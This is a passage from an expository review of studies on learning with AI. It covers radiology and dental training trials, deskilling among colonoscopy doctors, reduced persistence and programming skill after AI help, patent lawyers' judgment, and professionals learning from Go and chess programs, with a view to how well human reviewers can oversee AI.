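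Ordinary work also has pressures that a short experiment lacks. A radiologist with 80 scans to read before the evening has good reason to accept a plausible answer and move on. In some studies, people's unaided performance fell after they had worked with AI. The participants in the lung experiments were beginners, so they had a lot to learn and no established skill that could decline. The experiments used real scans and measured the trainer effect on cases where people had no help, but participants trained and took the test in a single session, so the experiments did not test whether the skill lasted beyond it.

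### Other trials that took the AI away

Many studies of AI in medical training never test people without the AI. One of the more impressive results in *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, a review by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), comes from RADHawk, a system that recommends reference material while trainees write their reports. Trainees who used it finished each case 162 seconds sooner and had 14% higher accuracy scores than a control group. They still had RADHawk when the researchers measured this, so the result is an effect of using the tool and doesn't show whether they would do better without it.

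Another review, *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, describes a brain-scan study in which trainees diagnosed correctly 55% of the time with AI and 30% without it. The review takes this as a sign that the AI could be useful for teaching, but the figures show only that trainees did better while they had help. *Augmenting the accuracy of trainee doctors in diagnosing skin lesions* (Kim, Na and colleagues, 2022) has the same problem, because it compared a control group's diagnoses with those doctors made with an algorithm's help. L-WISE's novices did judge skin lesions alone after training, but they had learned from selected and enhanced pictures, not from an AI's diagnoses.

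In one trial, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2020) did remove the AI after using it to teach medical students to find hip fractures. In *Artificial intelligence-based education assists medical students’ interpretation of hip fracture*, they first tested 30 students on 100 X-rays. A week later, half of the students judged another 100 X-rays with a program that highlighted possible fractures and left normal pictures unmarked. The program had been 91% accurate on a separate set of X-rays. After another week, all the students judged 100 X-rays without help.

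| Group | First test | With AI, after one week | Alone, after two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI training | 75.7% | 88.9% | 84.9% |
| Control | 75.9% | no session | 78.7% |

The AI group kept most of its improvement a week after losing the program. Its sensitivity and specificity both rose by about nine percentage points, so the students had not just become more willing to report a fracture. The group averages imply that its *d*′ rose from about 1.4 to 2.1, while the control group's rose from about 1.4 to 1.6.

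However, the control group had no middle session, so the AI group practised on 100 more X-rays. That extra practice could explain some of the improvement, since the Melbourne students had already shown how much novices can learn about hip fractures from ordinary labelled pictures. A fairer test of the AI would have had the control group study the same 100 X-rays with labels from the patients' records. The difference was also less certain than the headline result suggests. The AI group improved more than the control group (*p* = 0.042), but its final score was not significantly higher (*p* = 0.141). The second *p*-value implies a 95% confidence interval for the difference in final scores from roughly two points worse to 15 points better for the AI group.

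In a similar trial with chest X-rays, Dao and colleagues found no significant difference between students who trained with AI and a control group. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* suggests two reasons. The chest program had to look for many different problems and was less accurate than the hip program, and the students saw only 15 training cases instead of 100. The small number of cases can't be the whole explanation, because the students in the first lung experiment learned something from ten.

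Training with AI also failed to improve dental students' readings of X-rays. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students*, Alkattan, Alreshaid and colleagues (2026) taught 79 students to grade the depth of decay between teeth on a six-step scale from none to deep. The students were split into two groups, which each had a one-hour lesson from the same teacher using the same 20 X-rays. One group also saw copies on which an AI program had coloured areas of suspected decay. The next day, all the students graded 60 tooth surfaces on new X-rays without help.

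The AI group matched the experts' grade on 27.7 of the 60 surfaces and the conventional group on 27.4. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 4.7 surfaces in favour of conventional training to 5.4 in favour of AI. Neither group did better than it had before the lesson.

These students probably needed different labels from the AI. The program outlined suspicious areas but did not grade their depth, which was what the students were tested on. They would have had to work out the grade from the outline themselves, much as the novices who compared pairs of livers had to work out how to grade a single one. In the lung experiments, by contrast, the AI gave the same kind of answer that people later had to give on their own.

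Alkattan and colleagues conclude that AI training made the students more efficient, citing the AI group's smaller average error. On the final test, the AI group's answers were off by an average of 0.90 of a step, compared with 0.96 for the conventional group. Before the lesson, the averages were 0.81 and 0.84, so both groups got slightly worse, the AI group by a little less. The AI group also finished the final test faster, in 12.8 minutes compared with 15.8, but almost all of that difference existed before training, when the groups took 17.2 and 19.8 minutes. The AI group sped up by 4.4 minutes and the conventional group by 4.0.

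### Using the AI's inconsistency as a lesson

A teacher can also use an AI's answers without presenting them as correct. Fu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-view AI output variability as a teaching resource in a micro-course*, did this with ultrasound pictures of thyroid lumps. Doctors put each lump into a risk category based on features such as its shape and margins, to help decide whether to take a tissue sample. An AI program may put the same lump into different categories depending on whether it is given a lengthwise or a crosswise view.

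The researchers randomly assigned 52 residents to two versions of a 90-minute class. In the AI version, a teacher showed residents the program's conflicting answers and had them compare the views, look for the cause of the conflict and decide which view represented the lump best. The residents then justified their own choice of category. The control group discussed the same 20 lumps with the same teacher, but without the AI's answers or the questions about conflicting views. Both groups took tests of 20 new cases without AI. The table gives the average number of cases in which residents chose the same category as the experts.

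| Time of test | AI class | Ordinary class |
|---|---|---|
| Before the class | 11.6 | 11.5 |
| Immediately afterwards | 14.2 | 12.5 |
| After four weeks | 12.5 | 11.7 |

The AI class was clearly ahead straight after the lesson, by 1.7 cases. Four weeks later its lead had fallen to 0.7 cases and was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.078). This is a fairer comparison than the hip fracture trial's because the two groups had equal time, the same cases and the same teacher. But the AI class received both the AI's answers and the teacher's questions, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say how much each contributed. A teacher could ask residents to compare two views of a lump without any AI.

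### Whether the labels have to come from an AI

Labels from people may teach just as well as labels from an AI. Li and colleagues describe a trial in which 12 radiology residents learned to classify breast ultrasound pictures. Those who studied with a diagnostic program scored 52 out of 100 on average, those taught in person by an expert scored 54, and those who studied by themselves scored 38. With so few residents, the two-point gap is weak evidence that the expert taught better than the program, but both groups scored far higher than the self-study group. In a larger trial at several hospitals, residents learned to diagnose thyroid lumps over 18 months. AI-assisted training and specialist teaching both led to more accurate diagnoses than conventional training.

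Studying many ordinary cases can also produce a gain like the one in the first lung experiment. In *Improving the diagnostic performance of inexperienced readers for thyroid nodules*, 26 readers studied 3,000 thyroid cases by themselves, and their unaided accuracy rose from 68.0% to 71.2%. With AI help they then reached 75.8%. There was no control group, and the readers took the same test each time, so some of the improvement may have come from familiarity with the test. Only the 18 radiology residents improved significantly from self-study, which suggests that people need some background knowledge to learn from cases without a teacher.

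The main advantage of an AI's labels is therefore likely to be that they save experts' time. A program can label thousands of cases, including ones that arrived that morning, without an expert having to explain each one. The trials give little reason to expect better results from an AI at a hospital with plenty of confirmed diagnoses and willing teachers. They are more encouraging for a hospital that has neither, provided the program is accurate.

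### When everyone learns from the same AI

Labels from a single AI program reach many more learners than any one teacher could. Hospitals and companies often have several people check an important case, expecting one to catch what another misses. If those people all learned from the same AI, they may all miss the same thing, and their individual scores wouldn't show it.

He and colleagues looked for this by combining participants' diagnoses into majority votes of three. If each person is right with probability *p* and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

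*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

The first term covers the cases where all three are right, and the second covers those where exactly two are. If their errors were independent, three people who are each right 70% of the time would reach the right verdict 78.4% of the time. Real votes usually do worse because nearly everyone misreads some scans. The shortfall measures how much people's errors overlap.

The shortfall was 5.1 percentage points for people who had trained without AI and 6.4 for those who had trained with it. The AI training apparently made people's errors slightly more alike, lowering the accuracy of a three-person vote by about 1.3 points. The improvement in individual accuracy more than made up for this. An increase from 67.8% to 71.0%, as in the first experiment, would raise the accuracy of an independent vote from 75.6% to 79.6%, a gain of almost three points after subtracting the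 1.3. This loss would probably grow with the number of voters, since shared mistakes tend not to cancel out in a large group as independent ones do.

A simpler measure of shared errors, based on how often people are wrong about the same case, can give a false impression of progress because it falls automatically as people become more accurate. If two people are each wrong 32.2% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 10.4% of cases. If training reduces each person's error rate to 29.0%, that figure falls to 8.4%, although their errors are no more independent than before. A lower value after AI training therefore does not mean that people have kept their separate ways of judging. The majority-vote comparison avoids this problem by comparing each group's result with the one expected at its own level of accuracy.

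The thyroid trial also suggests that people who train together with AI come to judge more alike. Fu and colleagues measured how closely the residents in each group agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Both groups started at about 0.70. Straight after the lesson, agreement was 0.80 in the AI class and 0.73 in the ordinary class. Four weeks later, it was 0.78 and 0.69.

More accurate people tend to agree more because they more often choose the same right answer. But by the last test, the AI class's lead in accuracy had more than halved, while its lead in agreement had not shrunk. The residents seem to have kept a common way of reading the pictures after much of the accuracy benefit had faded, which would make them share more of their mistakes. A more favourable explanation is that their mistakes had become smaller, which could also keep agreement high because the measure gives partial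 credit when two people choose neighbouring categories.

The residents in the AI class did not simply come to share the AI's opinion. On the test straight after the lesson, residents chose a category before seeing the AI's answer. Each class made 520 of these judgments. The AI class differed from the AI in 165 of them and the ordinary class in only 74, although the ordinary class had never seen the AI's answers during the lesson. The ordinary class matched the AI 86% of the time but was right only 62.5% of the time, so the AI was wrong in at least 23% of those judgments. The AI class, which had spent the lesson examining the AI's contradictions, was more accurate and less likely to make the AI's mistakes.

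## When help from AI leaves people less able alone

The beginners in the lung-scan experiments became better at diagnosis while an AI system showed them its answers. In several other studies, people who had worked with AI did worse without it than they had before, or than people who had practised alone.

### How help takes the place of practice

Suppose the code reviewer's AI assistant marks a faulty line before she has read the change. She gets no practice at searching for the fault, and she makes no mistakes of her own to learn from. Instead, she practises reading a comment and agreeing with it, dozens of times a day.

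Something similar may happen to doctors who use AI to look for polyps, small growths in the colon. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when a program was marking polyps for them. Doctors who wait for the marks to appear are no longer practising how to search for polyps themselves.

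An experienced reviewer who relies on AI may lose a skill she once had, which is called deskilling, while a new reviewer may never acquire it. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* describes the second problem among junior programmers who leave debugging to AI. Never-skilling is harder to notice because the person may still be improving. Suppose a new reviewer's unaided score rises from 50 to 60 in her first year, while colleagues without an assistant go from 50 to 70. She has improved, but her score is ten points lower than it would have been without the assistant. Comparing people with their own past can reveal deskilling, but detecting never-skilling requires a comparison with people who learned without AI.

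### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy. The doctor pulls a camera back through the patient's colon, looking mainly for adenomas, polyps that can turn into cancer. An AI program can analyse the video and draw a box around anything that resembles a polyp. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma.

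Four centres in Poland began using such a program routinely in late 2021, but still performed some colonoscopies without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,443 of these unaided procedures, performed by 19 experienced doctors in the three months before the program arrived and the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%), according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, though the true drop could be small or large. Fortune (2025) reports that Romańczyk was surprised by the result and suspected that doctors had come to rely too much on the AI.

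The study had no comparison group of doctors who never received the program, so anything else that changed that winter could have lowered the detection rate. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists time trends, the season and case mix (the kinds of patients who came in) as possible causes. Case mix can matter a great deal. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over as in younger ones. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the odds were still 31% lower once the program had arrived. But patients also differ in why they come in. In Norway, Pedersen and colleagues found that people who came for a check-up after earlier polyps or cancer had about 2.5 times the odds of a sizeable polyp as people who came because of symptoms.

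The centres also became busier, and hurried doctors may search less carefully. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 in the first three months to 1,382 in the next three. A less likely explanation is that doctors were saving the AI for the patients with the most polyps. Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* reports that the centres assigned colonoscopies at random once they had the AI.

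### A follow-up in Norway

Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies at three Norwegian clinics. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
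| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the program, but there is no clear evidence that they kept this improvement afterwards. Their average rate stayed more than half of the improvement above where it began, partly because the three who had started with the lowest rates performed only 56 colonoscopies between them in the last phase. After adjusting for which doctor performed each colonoscopy, the odds of finding a polyp in that phase were 1.03 times what they had been at the start (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). This analysis did not adjust for changes in the patients, who were older by the last phase and less often had inflammatory bowel disease. Both changes make polyps more likely, so they could hide a small loss of skill.

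For the experienced doctors, the odds were 0.93 times the starting level, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would take their rate from 28.3% to about 23%, so a loss nearly as large as the Polish one remains possible. These doctors had found no more polyps with the program than without it. Perhaps they paid it little attention, so using it had little effect on their own skill.

In the Polish study, doctors were still using AI on other patients when they did their unaided procedures, whereas in the Norwegian study they had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, it resembles a habit of waiting for the AI's box, which doctors drop when the boxes stop appearing. Even temporary deskilling would be a problem for an overseer whose assistant fails without warning, because she would need her full skill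 immediately.

A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found that doctors' unaided detection of adenomas held steady after AI was introduced, and that the doctors who were already best at it improved faster. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary, called this a reassuring signal. However, Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors learn from three years of ordinary work, which could mask any harm from the AI. The Polish result is a good reason to keep measuring unaided detection, but a lasting loss looks doubtful on present evidence.

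### Giving up sooner

Randomised experiments avoid the weaknesses of a before-and-after comparison. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three online, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. People in the AI groups worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. It already had the solutions and would give one to anyone who typed "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning. The control groups worked on the same problems without AI. The table shows the results on the last three problems, which everyone was supposed to do alone.

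| Task | People | Solved, AI group | Solved, control | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably overestimates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying. In the second experiment, they selected people with a test given before anyone used AI. The gap shrank from 17 points to six, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

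People don't forget how to subtract fractions in fifteen minutes, so the AI group still had the skill in the ordinary sense, but some of them had stopped trying. Even if they would have solved every extra problem they skipped, that would explain only about half of the gap in each experiment. The rest may come from practice, since the control group had just worked through a dozen fractions and many in the AI group had not. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slower and harder by comparison, and that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do.

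Liu and colleagues' participants had little reason to persist, because their pay did not depend on their answers. The lung-scan experiments rewarded accuracy, and overseers risk losing their jobs if they do poorly. Participants were also tested immediately, so the effect might wear off within an hour.

### Mathematics practice and a new programming library

Having a chatbot give hints instead of answers can prevent much of the harm. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey one of two chatbots based on GPT-4, or no chatbot (the control group), while they practised mathematics. The plain chatbot would answer any question, while the guarded one had instructions to offer hints without revealing the answer. Compared with the control group, practice scores were 48% higher with the plain chatbot and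 127% higher with the guarded one. On a later exam without help, students who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than the control group, while those who had used the guarded one scored about the same as it.

The guarded chatbot had a very large tool effect and almost no trainer effect. We can't attribute its advantage over the plain chatbot to hints alone, because it also had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

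Adults learning on the job can also learn less when AI helps them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write both programs in full. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI, and the assisted group scored 4.15 points lower. That is about 15% of the available points, although the paper reports it as 17%. The assisted group did not finish the programs significantly faster.

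The gap was widest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and diagnose errors in code and so were the closest to a reviewer's job. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to resolve them on their own, which is probably how they learned. The AI group's lower scores are a case of never-skilling, since nobody had known Trio beforehand. More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, but the unassisted group did better at every level of experience.

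People in online experiments sometimes use AI even when told not to. In Shen and Tamkin's early trials, between a quarter and a third of the people given this instruction ignored it, until the researchers moved to another platform and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues relied on asking participants not to cheat, so some of the "unaided" answers in their study may have come from a chatbot.

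### Three months of patent drafting

Experienced patent lawyers appear to have become better judges by working with AI. David Autor, an economist at MIT, and six Google employees studied 133 lawyers at 11 American firms for three months. Two-thirds of the lawyers, chosen at random, received an AI drafting tool (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*). Outside attorneys then graded test drafts without knowing who had used it. Drafts written with the tool scored 0.34 standard deviations higher after ten days and 0.38 higher after 90. Junior lawyers gained most (The Signal, 2026, *Human Advancement*).

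At the end, the researchers took the tool away and had everyone review a patent application. The study's registered plan, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, describes the task as critiquing and correcting sample patents, so it tested how well they judged other people's work. Lawyers who had used AI scored 0.32 standard deviations higher overall than the control group. Among those with at least seven years' experience, the advantage was 0.45, enough to put the average AI user ahead of about two-thirds of the control group. The junior lawyers showed no average gain, but Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports more strong scores and more weak ones among them.

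Autor told Lichtenberg that AI was "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer", because only lawyers with a good foundation could build on it. This is plausible, but the evidence about juniors is thin. Only 24 juniors took the final test, seven of them in the control group, according to a Korean summary of the paper, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026). With groups of 17 and seven, a 95% confidence interval would extend roughly 0.9 standard deviations either way, so the juniors might have gained as much as the seniors did, or lost that much.

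Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, points out that only 91 of the 133 lawyers finished the study, and that Google paid for it and had business with the firms. The study is still some of the most relevant evidence for overseers, because it lasted months, involved professionals doing their own work, and ended with an unaided test of judgment.

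### Producing work and judging it

Most of these experiments had people produce something with AI, while overseers mainly judge what an AI system has produced.

| Study | Task with AI | Task alone |
|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues; Pedersen and colleagues | Looking for polyps | Looking for polyps |
| Liu and colleagues | Solving problems | Solving problems |
| Bastani and colleagues | Solving mathematics problems | Solving mathematics problems |
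| Shen and Tamkin | Writing programs | Understanding code and finding errors in it |
| Autor and colleagues | Drafting patents | Reviewing patents |

When an AI system solves a fraction problem, it can leave the person with nothing to do but copy the answer. A reviewer still has something to inspect, so reviewers may lose less skill than people did in mathematics. But many reviewers learned to recognise bad code by writing some and watching it fail. Shen and Tamkin's debugging results suggest that when AI writes the code, people lose some of the practice that makes them good at reviewing.

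The patent lawyers practised drafting too, yet the senior ones improved at reviewing. A lawyer who drafts with AI has to check and correct its drafts, and the seniors presumably knew enough to find the faults. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study were new to the library, so many of them couldn't have judged whether the assistant's code was good.

### What separates learning from dependence

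The most popular advice for helping people learn from AI without coming to depend on it is to give hints instead of full answers. Bastani and colleagues' experiment supports this, as do the patterns of use in Liu and colleagues' second experiment. People who said they had mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification and 77% for the control group. The three groups had done about equally well before the AI appeared. But people chose how to use the assistant, so those who mostly asked for answers may have cared less about the task from the start.

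Full answers don't always prevent learning. In Shen and Tamkin's study, two programmers had the assistant write their code and then questioned it until they understood the result. They averaged 86% on the quiz, while four who only pasted in its code averaged 39%. Two people are too few to prove much, but a larger experiment on writing had similar results. In *Learning not cheating* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), people who practised cover letters with an AI tool improved more than people who practised alone, although they put in less effort. People who only saw an AI-written letter, without being able to edit it, improved just as much as those who used the tool. A finished answer can evidently serve as a good example if the learner has reason to study it.

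Another proposal is to withhold help until the person has made an attempt. Most perceptual training works this way, and the pathology residents in Talbot's trial saw enhanced pictures only after they had answered. This ensures that people practice and lets them see their mistakes. But none of the generative AI experiments described here randomly varied whether help came before or after an attempt, and the lung-scan novices learned from answers they could see from the start.

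Who decides when help arrives may also matter. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* describes chess training in which all learners received tips at key moments, but some could also ask for help whenever they liked. On-demand help reduced these learners' practice and slowed their progress, even when they knew it was bad for them. An employer who tells reviewers to use their AI assistant sparingly may therefore achieve less than one who sets it to respond only after they have given their verdict.

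People need to see the evidence to learn to recognise something, as they could with the lung-scan display, but seeing it does not ensure that they learn. The Polish doctors could see the whole video, and the people in Liu and colleagues' experiments could read every problem they didn't solve. The lung-scan display named features that people could check for themselves, whereas a box around a polyp removes the doctor's need to search for it.

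Experience does not consistently predict the results either. Seniors gained more in the patent study, and *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found a similar pattern among 10,419 competitive programmers. Those who showed signs of relying heavily on AI improved more slowly, except for those on the rosters of elite competitions. The study was observational, and stronger programmers may use AI differently. But the doctors in Poland who apparently lost skill were all experienced, and the people who learned from the lung scans were beginners.

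Novices have also learned to program with AI without measurable harm. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who had used a code generator did as well as a control group when they worked without it. A week later they did slightly better than the control group, but the difference was not significant. They had to modify the generated code by hand, so they still practised working with code.

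These results best fit the explanation that people keep or gain the skills they continue to exercise while AI is helping. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) offers some support for this. In the experiment, 210 undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, with or without AI, and were tested without it immediately and a week later. Those who had AI spent less time drafting and more time reading. They learned more, and the advantage lasted a week. Later unaided essays improved most among students who had asked the AI to explain concepts rather than write text.

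The explanation is easy to apply once everyone knows who learned. But before giving reviewers an assistant, a company would have to decide which part of the work builds their judgment, and it could easily guess wrong. Searching a change for faults and deciding whether a marked line is faulty are separate skills, so an assistant that gives reviewers practice at judging marked lines may still weaken their ability to find faults themselves.

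### Explanations that address a likely mistake

Most AI explanations only justify the answer, so they don't automatically teach the reviewer. A reviewer who reads "this line is unsafe because the list may be empty" can agree without noticing why she had thought it was safe. A contrastive explanation starts from the choice she would probably have made and explains where it goes wrong. For example, the list looks like it is never empty because the function above fills it, but a second function can call this code before that happens.

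In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2025), Buçinca and colleagues tested a system that predicted what a person was likely to choose and explained how the AI's choice differed. In an experiment with 628 people, those who saw these explanations became better at making the decisions on their own than those who saw ordinary one-sided explanations, and their accuracy with the AI's help did not suffer.

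Like a counterfactual pair, this directs attention to the difference between the right category and a tempting wrong one. It also partly substitutes for an attempt, because it brings up the reviewer's probable mistake even if she hasn't made it yet. The system needs a good model of how people go wrong, just as the STRICT teaching algorithm did. If it predicts a mistake the reviewer would never have made, the explanation corrects a misunderstanding she doesn't have. The experiment compared one kind of explanation with another, so she might learn as much by judging the same cases alone and then seeing the right answers.

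## Teaching people patterns that a model found first

In nearly all the lessons described so far, human experts already knew what the learners had to learn, and AI only supplied better examples or cheaper labels. Radiologists, for example, could recognise a broken hip before anyone trained a network to find one. But an overseer of a system more capable than any person may need to recognise faults that no human teacher has noticed. If a model has found a pattern that identifies such faults, people might be able to learn it from the model.

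### A clue in the surrounding skin

Actinic keratoses are patches of sun-damaged skin that can turn into cancer. People often misdiagnose the pigmented kind, and neural networks do better. To find out why, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, 2020) made heat maps of the areas that had influenced their network's diagnoses. The skin around the lesion had more influence when the network diagnosed actinic keratosis. The average ratio of activity outside the lesion to activity inside it was 0.48, compared with 0.32 for the other diagnoses.

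Reliance on the background had a medical explanation here, although it is often a bad sign, as when DIFFusion changed the landscape instead of the grass. Years of ultraviolet light cause actinic keratoses, so the skin around them is always sun-damaged, while the skin around other lesions may not be. Tschandl and colleagues suspect that people miss this clue because they concentrate on the lesion.

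In a test of the idea, 189 medical students heard a half-hour introductory lecture and then diagnosed 25 pictures. The lecturer then told them to look for sun damage around actinic keratoses, and they diagnosed the same pictures again, without AI. Their accuracy rose from 32.5% to 47.3% on actinic keratoses and from 55.2% to 59.1% on all the pictures.

Six of the 25 pictures showed actinic keratoses. A gain of 14.8 points on those six would raise the overall score by about 3.6 points, which is nearly the whole increase, so accuracy on the other 19 pictures hardly changed. If the students had merely started calling every doubtful lesion an actinic keratosis, their accuracy on those 19 should have fallen.

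No control group took the test twice without hearing the clue. Seeing the pictures again may have helped a little, but it would be odd if that helped almost only with the diagnosis the clue was about. A bigger weakness is that the students retook the test immediately and on the same pictures, so the experiment does not show that they could use the clue on other patients or remember it a month later.

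Doctors already knew that sunlight causes these lesions, but the network's results showed that they weren't using this knowledge. Someone then had to work out from the heat maps what the network was responding to and put it into words. Later methods such as DIFFusion make that step easier by altering the feature in the image.

### Professional Go players after AlphaGo

A much larger, unplanned test of learning from AI took place in Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. Professionals have studied the game for centuries. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Leela, the first publicly available program to play better than the best professionals, followed in February 2017.

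Professionals soon began studying with such programs, which display several good moves, the chance of winning after each, and the likely replies. Tournament rules ban the programs during professional matches, so the match records show how well people play unaided.

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision-making?*, analysed 749,190 moves from matches played between 2015 and 2019. They scored each player's first 15 moves in a game by averaging

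(probability of winning after the player's move) − (probability of winning after the program's best move).

A program called Leela Zero estimated both probabilities. Before Leela's release, the average professional move was 2.47 percentage points worse than the program's choice. Afterwards the gap shrank by about 0.76 points, or 30.5%. The number of serious errors, moves that cut a player's chance of winning by ten points or more, fell by about a third.

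Every professional could use the programs, so Choi and colleagues had no proper control group and relied on indirect comparisons. Players under 27 improved more than older ones, who were probably slower to adopt the programs. Players in China and South Korea improved more than those in Japan, where AlphaGo had attracted less interest. An earlier program, Crazy Stone, was much weaker than the professionals, and its release in 2015 brought no improvement.

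Weaker programs can still help weaker players. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) found in *Training with AI* that early chess computers helped people improve by standing in for scarce human opponents. According to Choi and colleagues, only players who were worse than the computers benefited. Both results suggest that people learn most from a program that plays better than they do.

The players' higher scores probably reflect better play, because the programs they studied beat the best humans, and playing more like those programs should usually mean playing better. But Leela Zero, which scored the moves, resembles those programs, so imitating them would raise the players' scores even if the moves were no better. Choi and colleagues also found that younger players' share of wins against older ones rose from 53.1% to 58.5%. This is weaker evidence, because some of that rise may have happened anyway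 as the younger players gained experience.

### Understanding the moves or copying them

A professional could also have improved by memorising the openings a program played most often. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, by Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), looked for signs of this in 5.8 million moves, taken from the first 60 moves of professional games played from 1950 to 2021. Another program, KataGo, scored the moves. Move quality had changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after the strong programs arrived.

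About 60% of the moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and these improved too. This is weaker evidence against copying than it seems, because the programs display several good moves, so a player could have memorised one that wasn't the first choice.

The later moves are stronger evidence that players did more than memorise. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that appeared nowhere in the earlier records, so players could hardly have memorised the right reply, yet the quality of moves 21 to 50 also rose. Quality also rose for replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's recommendation, when a memorised sequence would no longer have been much use.

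Players also began trying new moves earlier in the game. Before strong programs appeared, the move that first made a game differ from all earlier recorded games was on average 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards it was 0.09 points worse. Shin and colleagues checked whether the programs had already invented these sequences by adding 600,000 moves from a program's games against itself to the earlier records. The trend towards novelty hardly changed.

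Memorisation therefore can't explain the whole improvement, but it may explain a good part of it. Choi and colleagues estimated that younger players had improved more than older ones by 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves of a game and by 0.050 over the first 180. These averages imply a difference of about 0.02 for moves 31 to 180, about a tenth of the difference over the first 30. Choi and colleagues think the opening offers the most to learn because the consequences of opening moves are hardest to calculate. Openings are also easy to prepare at home, since the same positions keep coming up.

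Good play in new positions also doesn't prove that players can explain their moves. Like other people who have learned from many examples, they may recognise a promising arrangement of stones without being able to state a rule.

### Finding an idea inside AlphaZero

Go players studied the programs' moves and worked out for themselves what to learn from them. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate individual ideas and teach those. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself. It uses a neural network to evaluate positions and suggest moves, and it searches through possible continuations. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had already found many human chess concepts in the network.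 Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that human players lacked.

They started with positions from AlphaZero's games where a stronger and a weaker version of the program disagreed about the best move. This favoured ideas that the program had learned late in its training.

At each layer, the network represents a position as a long list of numbers, *z*. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a list of weights, *v*, of the same length, which defines a direction in the space of possible positions. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score, *v* · *z*, for how strongly the position shows the concept.

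To find the weights, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search had chosen with a worse line that it had considered. If *z*⁺ₜ represents the position after *t* moves of the chosen line and *z*⁻ₜ the position after *t* moves of the worse one, the weights must satisfy

*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every *t*.

Suppose the lists had only two numbers, (3, 1) for the chosen line and (1, 2) for the other. The weights (1, 0) would give scores of 3 and 1, which satisfy the inequality, while (0, 1) would give 1 and 2, which don't. If the idea is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Setting every weight to zero would also satisfy the inequality but mean nothing. Among the remaining solutions, the method picks the one whose weights have the smallest sum, ignoring signs. This leaves most weights at zero and removes irrelevant information.

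### Filtering for teachability and novelty

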